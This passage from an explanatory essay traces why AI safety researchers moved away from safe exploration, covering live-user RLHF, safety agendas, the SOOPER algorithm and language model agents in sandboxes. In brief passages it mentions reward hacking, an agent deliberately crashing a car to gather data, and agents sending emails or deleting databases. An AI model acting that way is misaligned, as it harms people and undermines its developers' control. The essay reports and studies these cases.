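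Training also exposed some people to the model's outputs. The 70 workers who labelled data for Dai and colleagues had to judge texts in categories that included child abuse, terrorism and self-harm. The project offered them regular in-person meetings to protect their mental health, though Dai and colleagues do not report that anyone suffered.

Learning from live users removes the main protection. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model while people are using it. After the model answers a user, a second model uses the user's next message to score the answer +1, −1 or 0. For example, asking the same question again counts as dissatisfaction, and "that worked" counts as success. Training runs in the background, and the system sends the updated model to users at intervals. In tests with simulated users from different professions, the model adapted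 to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

The order of events in RLHF is reversed here. The system cannot score an answer until the user has read it and perhaps acted on it, so every experiment is run on a real person. Suppose a medical assistant leaves out a warning about alcohol as an experiment, and the user replies, "thanks, looks good". The system records a success. If the user becomes ill a week later, that information may never reach it. Wang and colleagues show that such learning is practical and fast, but their users were simulated, so their results provide no evidence about how often it would harm real users.

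A developer can avoid most of this risk by saving conversations, training on them separately and testing the new model before release, but the model then adapts more slowly. Ziegler and colleagues recommended a similar separation in 2019 to control the quality of labels. They had collected labels while the model trained, and often didn't discover that a worker's judgements were poor until the model had already learned from them.

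## Where the problem dropped out and where work continued, 2020 to 2026

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also co-wrote a successor five years later (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021). *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* described its list as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", but safe exploration was not among the twelve problems listed. The topic appeared only in passing or not at all in later AI safety agendas, while researchers in robotics and control continued to work on it.

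### Safety agendas from 2021 to 2025

Most of the other problems from 2016 are easy to recognise in the 2021 list. Reward hacking became "proxy gaming", negative side effects became "unintended consequences", and distributional shift moved to a section on rare and extreme events. Scalable oversight no longer had its own heading, but Hendrycks and colleagues still discuss how to verify statements that people could not check in a reasonable time. They note that some previously proposed safety problems had been discarded, but do not name them.

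The phrase "safe exploration" occurs only once in the document, in the title of the Safety Gym paper in the reference list. Hendrycks and colleagues cite that paper and Saunders and colleagues' work on the Blocker in a single sentence, where they suggest teaching systems to respect constraints and act cautiously. They also want agents to prefer reversible actions, an idea that Moldovan and Abbeel had made central to safe exploration. But they are concerned here with the side effects of pursuing an imperfect objective, not with how much damage a system may do while it is still learning.

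They do expect models to keep learning after release, because nobody training a model can anticipate every change in the world. The danger they see in this is that someone might feed the model corrupted data. They do not mention that the model might do damage by trying things out.

Hendrycks and colleagues also rated each problem for importance, neglect and tractability. They gave unintended consequences, the heading under which they cite the two papers, their highest score for neglect and their lowest for tractability. The neglect score meant that leading machine learning conferences consistently published few related papers. Though this may have been true of side effects in general, it describes constrained RL poorly. Brunke and colleagues report more than a thousand publications on safe RL by 2021.

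Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) does have a category that fits safe exploration. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems). Safe exploration fits under mistakes, which are harms that a system causes without knowing that it will. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Amodei and colleagues had also used a power grid to explain why exploration could become dangerous.

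Shah and colleagues put mistakes outside the scope of their paper, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them unlikely. They still name four remedies:

- making the AI more capable;
- keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes;
- using "shields" that verify whether its actions are safe;
- releasing it in stages.

The shields do much the same job as the Blocker. The first remedy resembles Hubinger's argument that a more capable agent makes fewer accidental errors, which he had put to Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, in their exchange of 2019 and 2020.

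Under these definitions, misalignment covers harm that a system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent. This would include some harm from exploration, such as when an agent deliberately crashes a car to collect data on crashes. An agent that presses an unlabelled button to find out what the button does is harder to classify. It doesn't know the button is harmful, so the harm looks like a mistake, but it knows it is taking a risk. Testing the agent beforehand may not help much, since it presses the button to learn something nobody has told it.

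An annual survey of technical AI safety, covering the year to the end of November 2025, sorted about 700 papers, posts and organisations by research agenda, and safe exploration was not one of the agendas. The nearest was "RL safety", whose description mentions reward learning, agents that learn the wrong goal, and agents that exploit loopholes in their instructions. All three concern what an agent tries to achieve rather than the damage it does while learning how to achieve it. RL safety has 11 entries, compared with 44 for a single technique for interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. The survey focused on preventing large unintended harm from future systems, so there was little reason to include research on today's robots.

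*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, does name safe exploration. It is the last of three examples under "Safe reinforcement learning & control", one of 27 topics in the list. The 27 leave out a few topics that the author considers less closely associated with safety. The author warns that the list probably favours the areas they know best.

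Other headings in the same taxonomy cover related methods, including containment and sandboxing, monitoring a system as it runs, and having a model abstain when it is uncertain. Any of these could limit the harm from exploration, but a researcher can work on them without thinking about exploration. For example, restricting an agent's network access protects against harm whether the agent is experimenting, has misunderstood its task or has bad intentions.

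### Why counts of papers disagree

Counts of published research are more confusing than the agendas. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that safe exploration was a small but growing topic and expected it to attract more work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted safety research into eight types of risk, and unsafe exploration was the fifth most common. A classification of conference papers from 2026 has no category for it.

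| | Juric and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2026 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the papers came from | Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar | Web of Science and Scopus, plus papers traced from 11 influential ones | Three machine learning conferences: ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| Period | 1985 to 2019 | Up to November 2023 | 2019 to 2026 |
| Method | Keyword searches | Two researchers annotated 383 papers | A language model read 55,794 titles and abstracts |
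| Safe exploration | Small and growing | Fifth of eight types of risk | Not among 17 subdomains |

Juric and colleagues counted a paper if the terms "AI" and "safe exploration" both appeared anywhere in its database record. In Scopus, this search also covers reference lists, so a paper like *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* could count as research on safe exploration because of one citation. The search would also miss a paper on constrained RL that used neither term. Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. This limits false matches but doesn't show how many relevant papers the searches missed.

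They based their forecast partly on demand. They thought near-term uses in fields such as transport, medicine and robotics were driving much of the growth in AI safety research, and that preventing catastrophic mistakes during training was a "non-negotiable need" for any system that learned in the real world. They recommended more work on overriding an agent's dangerous actions. They found only one survey to list under safe exploration, García and Fernández's from 2015, compared with eight on interpretability.

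Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched more broadly, combining terms such as "reinforcement learning" with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in a good deal of control engineering. They found 2,783 candidate papers, including those they traced from other papers, and kept 383 after reading them. They also defined unsafe exploration broadly, including violations of constraints, errors by systems that keep learning after release, and unintended behaviour caused by a wrongly specified reward. Amodei and colleagues had treated that last problem as separate from exploration.

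Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that applied only to one particular use of AI, so they probably left out many studies of specific robots. Safe RL still formed one of four clusters when they mapped which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts, with its own vocabulary of constraints, stability and convergence. The most cited papers they list under unsafe exploration include the Safety Gym benchmark paper.

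The 2026 classification defines safety much more narrowly. Its safety category covers research on frontier models and misalignment, while reliability, fairness and general capabilities each have their own category. The language model assigned 2,328 papers (4.2%) to safety. The largest subdomains are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. The "control" subdomain has nine papers, but in AI safety the word now usually refers to preventing sabotage by a model that may be misaligned, rather than to controlling turbines or aircraft.

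These conferences did publish work on the subject, even though it had no category. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) cites at least six papers on safe RL that appeared at the three conferences between 2021 and 2025. The language model must have put such papers in another subdomain or outside safety altogether. General capabilities seems the most likely place, since a paper about keeping a simulated robot away from obstacles has little to do with frontier models or misalignment.

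About 91% of the safety papers in the 2026 classification come from conferences held in 2024 or later, after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had finished their search. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes the last of that year's three conferences. When a field grows this fast, a topic can easily become less visible without losing any of its researchers. If 20 papers a year had been about safe exploration and had been classified as safety research, they would have made up a fifth of the safety papers in 2023 and 2% in 2026.

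Juric and colleagues were therefore right that research on safe exploration would grow, but much of the growth happened in a field that many AI safety researchers no longer considered part of their own. None of these studies counts annual papers on safe exploration using a consistent definition, so they do not show whether work on it within AI safety shrank or grew more slowly than other work.

### Research in robotics and control after 2020

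In robotics, the original reasons for studying safe exploration still applied, and researchers kept developing new methods, including several from 2026 for drones and for robots that learn under human supervision.

Wendl and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, divide the field's methods into two kinds. Some have mathematical proofs of safety but are hard to use on complicated robots. These include Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm and SafeMDP, both designed for environments with a limited number of distinct states. Others, such as CPO, use deep neural networks and can handle complicated robots, but they usually fail to keep the agent safe while it learns.

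Several algorithms since 2020 have tried to combine the strengths of both, and Wendl and colleagues point out a weakness in each:

- **SAILR (2021)** hands control to a backup policy when an action looks too risky, and trains the agent to avoid such interventions. Its guarantee of good performance depends on the interventions becoming rare, but there is no proof of when they will.
- **MASE (2023)**, the method by Wachi and colleagues that broke no constraints in its Safety Gym tests, relies on an emergency stop that works in any state. A robot arm may have one, but an aircraft in flight does not.
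- **ActSafe (2025)** is provably safe and eventually finds a good policy. It explores without regard to reward at first, so it may perform very badly in the meantime.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most studies of safe RL used simulated environments, and that research on physical robots remained limited. So even in the field that kept working on safe exploration, much of the evidence came from settings where a mistake did no harm.

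### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm is called SOOPER, for "Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL". One of them, Andreas Krause, had worked on SafeMDP ten years earlier. SOOPER starts with a policy that is safe but not very good, which may come from an imperfect simulator or recorded data. For a car that has to get past obstacles, this policy could be to take a slow, wide detour.

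The agent also learns a model of its environment, made up of several neural networks that each predict what will happen after an action. Where their predictions differ, the agent has probably seen too little data, so it uses the spread of the predictions, σ, to measure its uncertainty.

#### The rule for handing over control

As in Safety Gym, each run has a cost budget, d. Before every action, the agent estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the safe policy finish the run. It adds a penalty of λσ for each predicted step, where λ sets how cautious the agent is. It may take the action only if

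cost so far + γᵗ × (estimated future cost + penalties) < d,

where γᵗ is the usual discount for things that happen later. If the total reaches d, the safe policy takes over.

Suppose, ignoring the discount, that a car has a budget of 10 and has already incurred costs of 4. It considers a shortcut between two obstacles, which the model expects to lead to further costs of 3. The car has never driven there, so the penalties add another 5. The total is

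4 + 3 + 5 = 12,

and the safe policy takes over. After more driving nearby, the networks agree better and the penalties fall to 2. In the same situation the total is now 9, so the car may try the shortcut. The obstacles have not moved and the budget is the same, but the car knows more.

The rule is close to the safety function that Hans and colleagues used for a simulated gas turbine in 2008. Unlike that function, SOOPER adds up costs over the whole run instead of looking for the single worst step, and it counts uncertainty against an action.

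SOOPER also resembles the trusted policy oversight that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016. Its penalties are meant to guard against an over-optimistic model, but they depend on disagreement among its networks. If the networks all make the same error, the penalty will be small and the agent will be overconfident.

#### Practising inside the model

Most of the trial and error takes place inside the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A practice run ends when the safe policy would have taken over in reality. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would have earned from there.

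This gives the agent a reason to depart from the safe policy only where it can do better. If the safe policy would earn 40 points from a certain position and the agent has found a permitted route worth 60, it learns to take that route. If its own best route is worth 30, it does better to let the safe policy take over. Wendl and colleagues tested a version in which practice runs continued after the safe policy took over. The agent got no signal that it was triggering the safe policy, and it kept incurring high costs in the two tasks they examined.

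In practice runs, the agent also earns a bonus for going where the networks disagree. The resulting policy then seeks out those places in the real environment, as far as the safety rule allows, and collects data there. The new data may reveal a better way to do the task, and they also reduce the penalties, which permits more actions. SafeMDP had enlarged its safe area in a similar way. SOOPER expands the safe area and learns the task at the same time, whereas earlier methods often expanded the safe area first.

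#### The guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. CPO was designed in 2017 to have this property but did not achieve it in Safety Gym. Like most limits in constrained RL, the budget applies only to the average cost.

They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent gives up while it learns. Compared with the best policy that respects the budget, the total shortfall over N episodes grows no faster than

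Γ^(7/2) × √N,

apart from a constant factor. Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from the data. If Γ stayed the same, 100 times as many episodes would reduce the limit on the average shortfall per episode tenfold. That is much faster than Plaut and colleagues' guarantee for agents that ask for help, although the two results rest on different assumptions.

However, Γ grows as the agent collects data, and the average shortfall approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. This strict condition limits the result to environments that behave fairly smoothly.

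The proofs need other assumptions as well:

- The safe policy must keep within the budget under every version of the environment that the agent initially considers possible.
- Small changes in state or action must have only limited effects, and the designer must know those limits.
- The true behaviour of the environment must lie within the range of uncertainty that the model reports.

Neural networks' estimates are not guaranteed to be reliable. Wendl and colleagues found theirs reliable in practice, but the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments. There was a similar gap between SafeMDP's proof and its test on Martian terrain.

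#### From simulation to a real car

The first experiments tested whether an agent could safely correct for a faulty simulator. Wendl and colleagues trained safe policies in simulators with the wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length or motors of the wrong strength. They then continued training with the right physics on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and navigation in Safety Gym. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that kept to the limit. The comparison included SAILR and two standard constrained RL methods, all starting from the same safe policy.

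Each cost in these experiments was an average over 128 runs, so it does not show how bad the worst run was. SOOPER also kept to the limit when Wendl and colleagues added random errors to its actions, of up to an eighth of their full range, but the proofs do not cover such errors.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a spot behind three tyres without hitting them. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in both its controls and the cameras that tracked it. They trained its safe policy in a simulator based on the physics of cars, and ran the whole training process five times. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the safe policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. The car also learned to drive well and stayed within the limit when they trained the safe policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead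 of in the simulator.

The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at twice the speed counted four times as much. This partly answers Eckel and colleagues' objection that cost limits treat severe and minor accidents alike, though the designer has to know what makes an accident severe, which is easy for a race car.

Another test showed how much the initial policy contributes. Wendl and colleagues took a Safety Gym task and halved the radius of the goal the robot had to reach. SOOPER began with a policy trained on the larger goal and learned the new task quickly. A robot with the same starting policy but a simple braking rule as its backup stayed within the limit and learned more slowly. Robots that had to learn a policy from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes, even when a safe policy was available to take over. Abbeel and Ng's helicopter had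 similarly depended on a human pilot's demonstrations.

This dependence on an initial policy also limits where the method can be used. Someone must supply a policy that is safe under every plausible version of the environment, and must write down or measure the costs. The builders of a race car can do both, but Amodei and colleagues worried about systems whose designers could not list the dangers in advance, and SOOPER does not help with those systems.

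Wendl and colleagues leave two other problems for future work. One is to ensure that the agent avoids particular states with high probability, instead of keeping its average cost within a budget. The other is to learn from a single run without resets. SOOPER's theory depends on resets, so it does not cover the setting that Moldovan and Abbeel studied in 2012.

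## Why AI safety researchers turned to other problems

Robotics researchers kept developing safe exploration methods after 2020, so the question is why AI safety researchers chose to work on other problems. There are six plausible explanations, which have different implications for when the shift happened and which researchers made it.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Who should have moved |
|---|---|---|
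| The leading AI systems no longer needed dangerous trials | When language models overtook RL agents, around 2018 to 2020 | People who study the leading systems, but not roboticists |
| Researchers came to see accident avoidance as a capabilities problem | As the argument spread, from about 2017 | Anyone it persuaded, at companies or universities |
| Robotics already served the problem | From 2016, when the literature was already large | People who look for neglected problems |
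| Laboratories changed their products and staff | Suddenly, at closures and departures | Employees of those laboratories |
| Alignment methods for language models had immediate commercial use | After the first commercial language models, 2020 to 2022 | Company researchers and newcomers |
| The work continued under other names | No fall in the amount of work | Nobody |

### Where the researchers went

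Amodei returned to safe exploration in 2019 as a co-author of the Safety Gym paper, but by then he had also spent two years on human feedback. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that Amodei was his manager at OpenAI in 2017. Christiano had considered testing the method with feedback generated by a program, but Amodei convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In 2021 Amodei and Olah founded Anthropic, which builds language models, with other former OpenAI employees. Olah studies how those models work internally.

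Schulman, Christiano, Steinhardt and Mané, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also took up different subjects. Schulman worked on RLHF, and a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* credits his team with building ChatGPT. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and then moved to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit (Filan, 2021). Steinhardt co-wrote the 2021 list of problems that left out safe exploration. Mané left AI safety for open-source software.

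The other two Safety Gym authors were Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam. Ray co-wrote the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. In his thesis, finished in spring 2021, Achiam thanks four colleagues for "the work we did together on the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI". The past tense suggests that the team had broken up or that he had left it, but he gives no date or reason.

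Jan Leike, first author on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, followed a similar path. He was working on the safety of RL agents at DeepMind when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him. In 2021 he took over Christiano's team at OpenAI, and he lists InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 among his projects there. He later moved to Anthropic.

University researchers shifted to other problems much less. Andreas Krause helped develop SafeMDP in 2016 and SOOPER in 2026, and Stuart Russell's colleagues at Berkeley kept proving theorems about agents that ask for help. This pattern fits the explanations that concern laboratories and their leading systems better than the idea that researchers across the field changed their minds, because an argument about the nature of accidents would apply equally in universities and laboratories.

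### An early bet on language models

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers began moving towards language models before the company had one to sell. In mid-2017 Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype that applied human feedback to an older kind of language model, but the results did not justify a larger version. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, convinced that language was the most important area for this research. In 2018 he started a larger team, which produced Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 the following year. By the time OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, some of its safety researchers had been working towards language models for more than two years.

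Christiano thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions and to train it on their evaluations. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to considered this impractical because human judgements are expensive, so they took no interest in the deeper problems it might run into. He wanted to get this method, RLHF, working so that researchers could study where it failed. He also argues that much earlier alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and that some of it would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human feedback. He does not say whether he includes safe exploration in that earlier research.

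In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leike said that he, Christiano and Amodei had each independently concluded that training on human preferences was the right approach. He also said that a few years before the interview, developers had seemed likely to reach artificial general intelligence by training deep RL agents in simulated environments. He found language models, which had since become the leading systems, more favourable for alignment because they already know a great deal about people and can discuss moral questions.

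Unlike an RL agent with no prior knowledge, a language model can often describe a hazard before it has taken any action. A researcher who expected advanced AI to grow out of language models therefore had less reason to worry about how an agent would learn without prior knowledge. Leike did not draw this conclusion about safe exploration himself, but it follows naturally from his reasons for optimism.

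### Robots that learned in simulation

OpenAI decided to end its robotics research in October 2020, eleven months after Ray and colleagues had predicted that RL training would move into the real world. The decision became public in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the robotics team, mentioned it on a podcast (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). In VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company made the decision because other approaches, such as RLHF, led to faster progress in its RL research.

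Zaremba's own account, in Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, is mostly about data. His team had expected to go far with RL and data the robots generated themselves. He came to believe that pretraining gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", but robotics had no equivalent of the huge amount of text language models learn from. Video might eventually fill the gap, but it takes far more computing power than text, and the resulting models might be too large to control a robot in real time. He preferred areas with only one or two such obstacles. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it.

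OpenAI's decision to drop robots probably doesn't explain why it dropped safe exploration, because its robotics work had hardly needed safe exploration. The team's best-known system, a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, drew on the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. Even a thousand real hands working day and night would have taken 13 years to collect that much, so the team trained the system in simulation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) gives the practical reasons for using simulation, which are that physical robots are slow and expensive, and they break. It quotes the AI researcher Julian Togelius, who considered it unreasonable to use physical robots for any kind of learning that needs so many episodes.

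Simulation had already removed most of the dangerous trials at OpenAI before the shift to language models. Closing the robotics team removed the prospect of such trials, which Ray and colleagues had given in 2019 as the reason for working on safe exploration. The company's most promising systems now learned from text, and nobody there had to plan for moving a robot's training out of the simulator.

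### Two archived toolkits

OpenAI has marked the Safety Gym code as archived, with no updates expected. This may reflect OpenAI's general retreat from RL environments more than a judgment about safe exploration. OpenAI also stopped maintaining Gym, its much more widely used toolkit for ordinary RL. The outside maintainers who took over Gym, and later formed a non-profit called the Farama Foundation, recall that it often could not be installed properly at the time. Safety Gym also depended on simulation software that stopped receiving updates after 2021, so keeping it usable would have taken substantial work.

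Outsiders did that work too. A group at Peking University created a successor in January 2023, and its code was still receiving updates in February 2025, according to the project's Ecosyste.ms page, *Safety-Gymnasium*. The same group developed Safe RLHF, so its members could work on language models without giving up robots. The archiving is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of whether there was more research to do.

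### Whether arguments changed anyone's mind

The timing fits the capabilities argument, which predates safe exploration's disappearance from a prominent agenda in 2021. Leike and colleagues argued in 2017 that training already encourages robustness, and Hubinger made his case about accidents in late 2019.

But a researcher who dropped every problem that developers would solve anyway would have dropped RLHF too. Zaremba said that OpenAI began its work on human feedback for safety and then found that it improved capabilities. He suspected that safety and capabilities "may be the same thing", because a developer who wants to sell a model must also be able to control it. Safety researchers knew about this overlap and still worked on RLHF. In response to the objection that RLHF speeds up dangerous progress, Christiano estimates that his work at OpenAI sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent in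 those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and he thinks the benefits justified this.

The overlap with capabilities therefore explains at most part of why researchers preferred RLHF to safe exploration. They may also have cared about the kind of accident each might prevent. Better human feedback might help with an AI that deliberately works against people, whereas most safe exploration research dealt with collisions. Amodei drew a similar distinction in 2016, when he named side effects and reward hacking as the problems most closely connected to the extreme scenarios. As more researchers came to worry about human extinction, they had a reason to prefer problems connected to it, even if they had never read the exchange between Hubinger and Shah.

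The explanation that AI safety researchers left safe exploration because roboticists were already working on it depends on diminishing returns. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, a newcomer to a field of 50 people adds about ten times as much as a newcomer to a field of 500. By that reasoning, AI safety researchers should have avoided safe exploration from the start, because in 2016 Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. But OpenAI set up a team for it and built a benchmark. Diminishing returns may help explain why nobody replaced that team, though none of the first-hand accounts gives this reason.

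Achiam's thesis also makes it doubtful that safety researchers deliberately left accidents to the engineers. He found that most of them knew little about how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers manage risk through hazard analysis, written safety requirements and reviews throughout a system's life. Because it is hard to specify how an AI should behave, some had decided that the older methods of specification would not apply and could be ignored. Achiam thought this threw "the baby out with the bathwater". He adds that few people held the extreme form of this view, though milder versions were common.

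His thesis suggests another reason for moving on. He writes that even the best constrained RL algorithm in the world would not enable a question-answering system to give reliable medical advice without correct medical data and ways to test the answers. He wanted tools for assessing hazards in particular applications, as well as better learning algorithms for toy tasks. He directed this criticism at AI safety research in general, including his own benchmark.

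### What companies and newcomers found useful

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It sorts them into categories drawn partly from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but none of the categories is safe exploration. The largest is "enhancing human feedback", with 31 papers (39%). Interpretability has 19 papers and robustness has 10.

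Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial reasons to do each kind of research:

- **Reputation:** customers and potential employees may prefer a company that they consider safe.
- **Regulation:** the research may help a company comply with present or future laws.
- **Usefulness:** the research may improve the product.

RLHF does well on all three because it makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at doing what users ask. Delaney and colleagues consider the gain in usefulness the largest benefit.

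They did not assess safe exploration, but their three tests suggest that a company selling a chatbot had very few reasons to invest in it. Customers do not see what a model does in training, so a clean training record would do little for the company's reputation. The regulations they discuss mostly concern how finished systems behave. Constrained RL could also make a product worse, as the low rewards of the Lagrangian agents in Safety Gym suggest. A company training robots among people would still have had strong reasons to invest in the problem.

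Commercial incentives do not explain all of the study's findings. Interpretability was the second-largest category, although it benefited products only indirectly. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the category's size may reflect the company's particular values and history. The study counts only published work. It also begins in 2022, after the leading researchers had moved to other problems, so it cannot show why they moved.

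People disagree about how valuable RLHF was at first. Under Christiano's post, one commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as a $10 billion investment. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that releasing a conversational assistant directly to the public mattered more. Leike, on the other hand, was struck by how much RLHF had achieved in InstructGPT. People preferred the outputs of a small version to those of the original GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger.

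These views can be reconciled because Leike was comparing RLHF with no such training at all, while Christiano was comparing it with the next best method. On either account, models that follow instructions were much easier to sell than models that only continue a text. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 only in 2020, after Christiano and Irving had made their decisions in 2017 and 2018. Money therefore came too late to have started the move, though it could have accelerated it.

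It probably had more influence on who joined the field. A machine learning professor who worked on alignment before it was popular recalls that few colleagues took it up out of curiosity or fear of catastrophe. In his account, interest surged from 2020 because large language models could do far more than people could easily get them to do, which made alignment a practical problem with commercial value. Before that, professors had often told students who wanted to work on alignment that it was a waste of time. Separately, in 2021 and 2022, established researchers began telling him that they were worried about human extinction.

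This is one person's recollection, but Leike also reported in 2023 that ChatGPT had helped convince machine learning researchers that the alignment problem was real. Both accounts concern people entering the field. They suggest that safe exploration would have become a smaller part of AI safety even if everyone working on it had stayed, because most newcomers came to work on language models.

#### The influence of funders

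There is much less evidence about funders. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for "Trial without Error" in 2017, so some AI safety money did go to safe exploration. Delaney and colleagues wrote partly to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They identified three approaches that might progress slowly without outside support: building models with bad tendencies in order to study them, safety when several AI systems interact, and "safety by design", which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave. The proofs for SOOPER and SafeMDP would arguably fit in the last category, but Delaney and colleagues do not mention exploration there. None of this shows whether funders drew researchers away from safe exploration or supported what researchers already wanted to do.

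### An argument about horses

In 2018, after an AI safety workshop run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder, a researcher wrote an essay that questioned whether the field's current work would last. Many people in the field studied small, artificial problems in the hope that the solutions would carry over to much more powerful systems. The researcher cited *AI Safety Gridworlds* as an example and argued that these solutions might depend on the AI methods of the time and might become useless once those methods changed.

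The comparison is with New York in the 1890s, when more than 100,000 horses worked in the city and their manure seriously threatened public health. A sensible engineer would have looked for better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses, and solutions to the manure problem were no longer needed. Cars brought new problems, exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which nobody working on manure could have foreseen. Even problems that outlasted the horses needed new solutions. Pedestrians were still in danger, but the measures that protect them from cars, such as stop lights, were not based on ways of handling runaway horses.

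The essay lists features of AI research that might similarly become obsolete within decades, including RL itself, the Markov decision process, separate phases of training and use, and actions whose effects the designer specifies in advance. Steinhardt and Christiano were among those who commented on a draft. They suggested that some safety research might survive such a change. The author accepted this for the most philosophical work but doubted it for the rest.

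The change came sooner than the essay predicted. Within about two years, the most promising systems were learning mainly from text, and a robot knocking over vases in Safety Gym had little to do with how they were trained. The essay's argument accurately predicted that researchers would lose interest in particular problems.

The essay's predictions about which problems and methods would last were less accurate. It named specifying rewards at scale as a task that might become irrelevant, but RLHF soon made that task more important. Researchers also reused constrained RL in Safe RLHF, so the method outlasted the problem it was meant to solve.

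The analogy also assumes that the old technology never returns. Unlike horses in New York, large-scale RL returned when developers began to train reasoning models. A researcher who gave up safe exploration in 2020 because the leading systems learned from fixed text was right about those systems, but could not infer from them how later systems would learn.

### What carried on under other headings

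Several safe exploration methods survived under other names. Under robustness, Delaney and colleagues describe a fail-safe process that takes over when an AI meets an unusual situation, for example by bringing a self-driving car to a controlled stop. Hans and colleagues' gas turbine had a backup policy for the same purpose. The research that still excites Christiano includes ways to prevent failures so serious that even a very low rate would be unacceptable, which he discussed in his 2016 post on catastrophes.

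Ray and colleagues had used the cost rate to count harm while a system was learning, but that practice did not carry over. A fail-safe for a finished car does not limit what happens while the car is learning to drive. Relabelling therefore explains why safe exploration looks more neglected in lists of topics than its methods are, but not why AI safety researchers stopped pursuing its original aim.

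### Which explanations fit best

The change in the leading systems is the best-supported explanation. It fits the timing and the difference between company and university researchers, and it is close to the reasons Leike and Zaremba gave for their own decisions. The support is still indirect, because both were explaining why they preferred language models, not why anyone gave up safe exploration.

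Commercial value explains the growth of alignment research after 2020 better than it explains researchers' decisions before then. The capabilities argument gave researchers a respectable reason to leave accidents out of their plans, but there is little evidence that it led anyone to change jobs. Existing work in robotics may have discouraged new people from taking up safe exploration, though this is a guess based on how researchers often choose problems.

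Inside OpenAI, the technical promise of language models, their commercial value and staff changes are almost impossible to separate as explanations. The same few managers decided all three within about two years, and each made the others more attractive. Google DeepMind provides a partial comparison. It kept a robotics team, but its 2025 safety plan still put mistakes out of scope, so a laboratory could leave safe exploration out of its plans without closing its robotics team. A laboratory that led in language models but had no product to sell would better test the commercial explanation, but all three leading companies were selling their models by the time these agendas appeared.

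## Language model agents that act on live systems, 2025 to 2026

Researchers lost interest in safe exploration while the leading systems learned from text, where a failed attempt harmed nobody. Language model agents can do harm when they fail, because they act through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. A computer can discard a chatbot's bad answer before anyone reads it, but it cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or restore a deleted database without a backup.

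Developers keep most of this training in sandboxes, isolated copies of computer systems that should prevent any effect on the outside world. Sandboxes resemble the simulators in which OpenAI trained its robotic hand, where a mistake cannot damage real equipment, just as flying a simulated helicopter cannot crash a real one. They give weaker protection because the agent's commands run on a real computer, which only software separates from all the others.

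### The case for learning from experience

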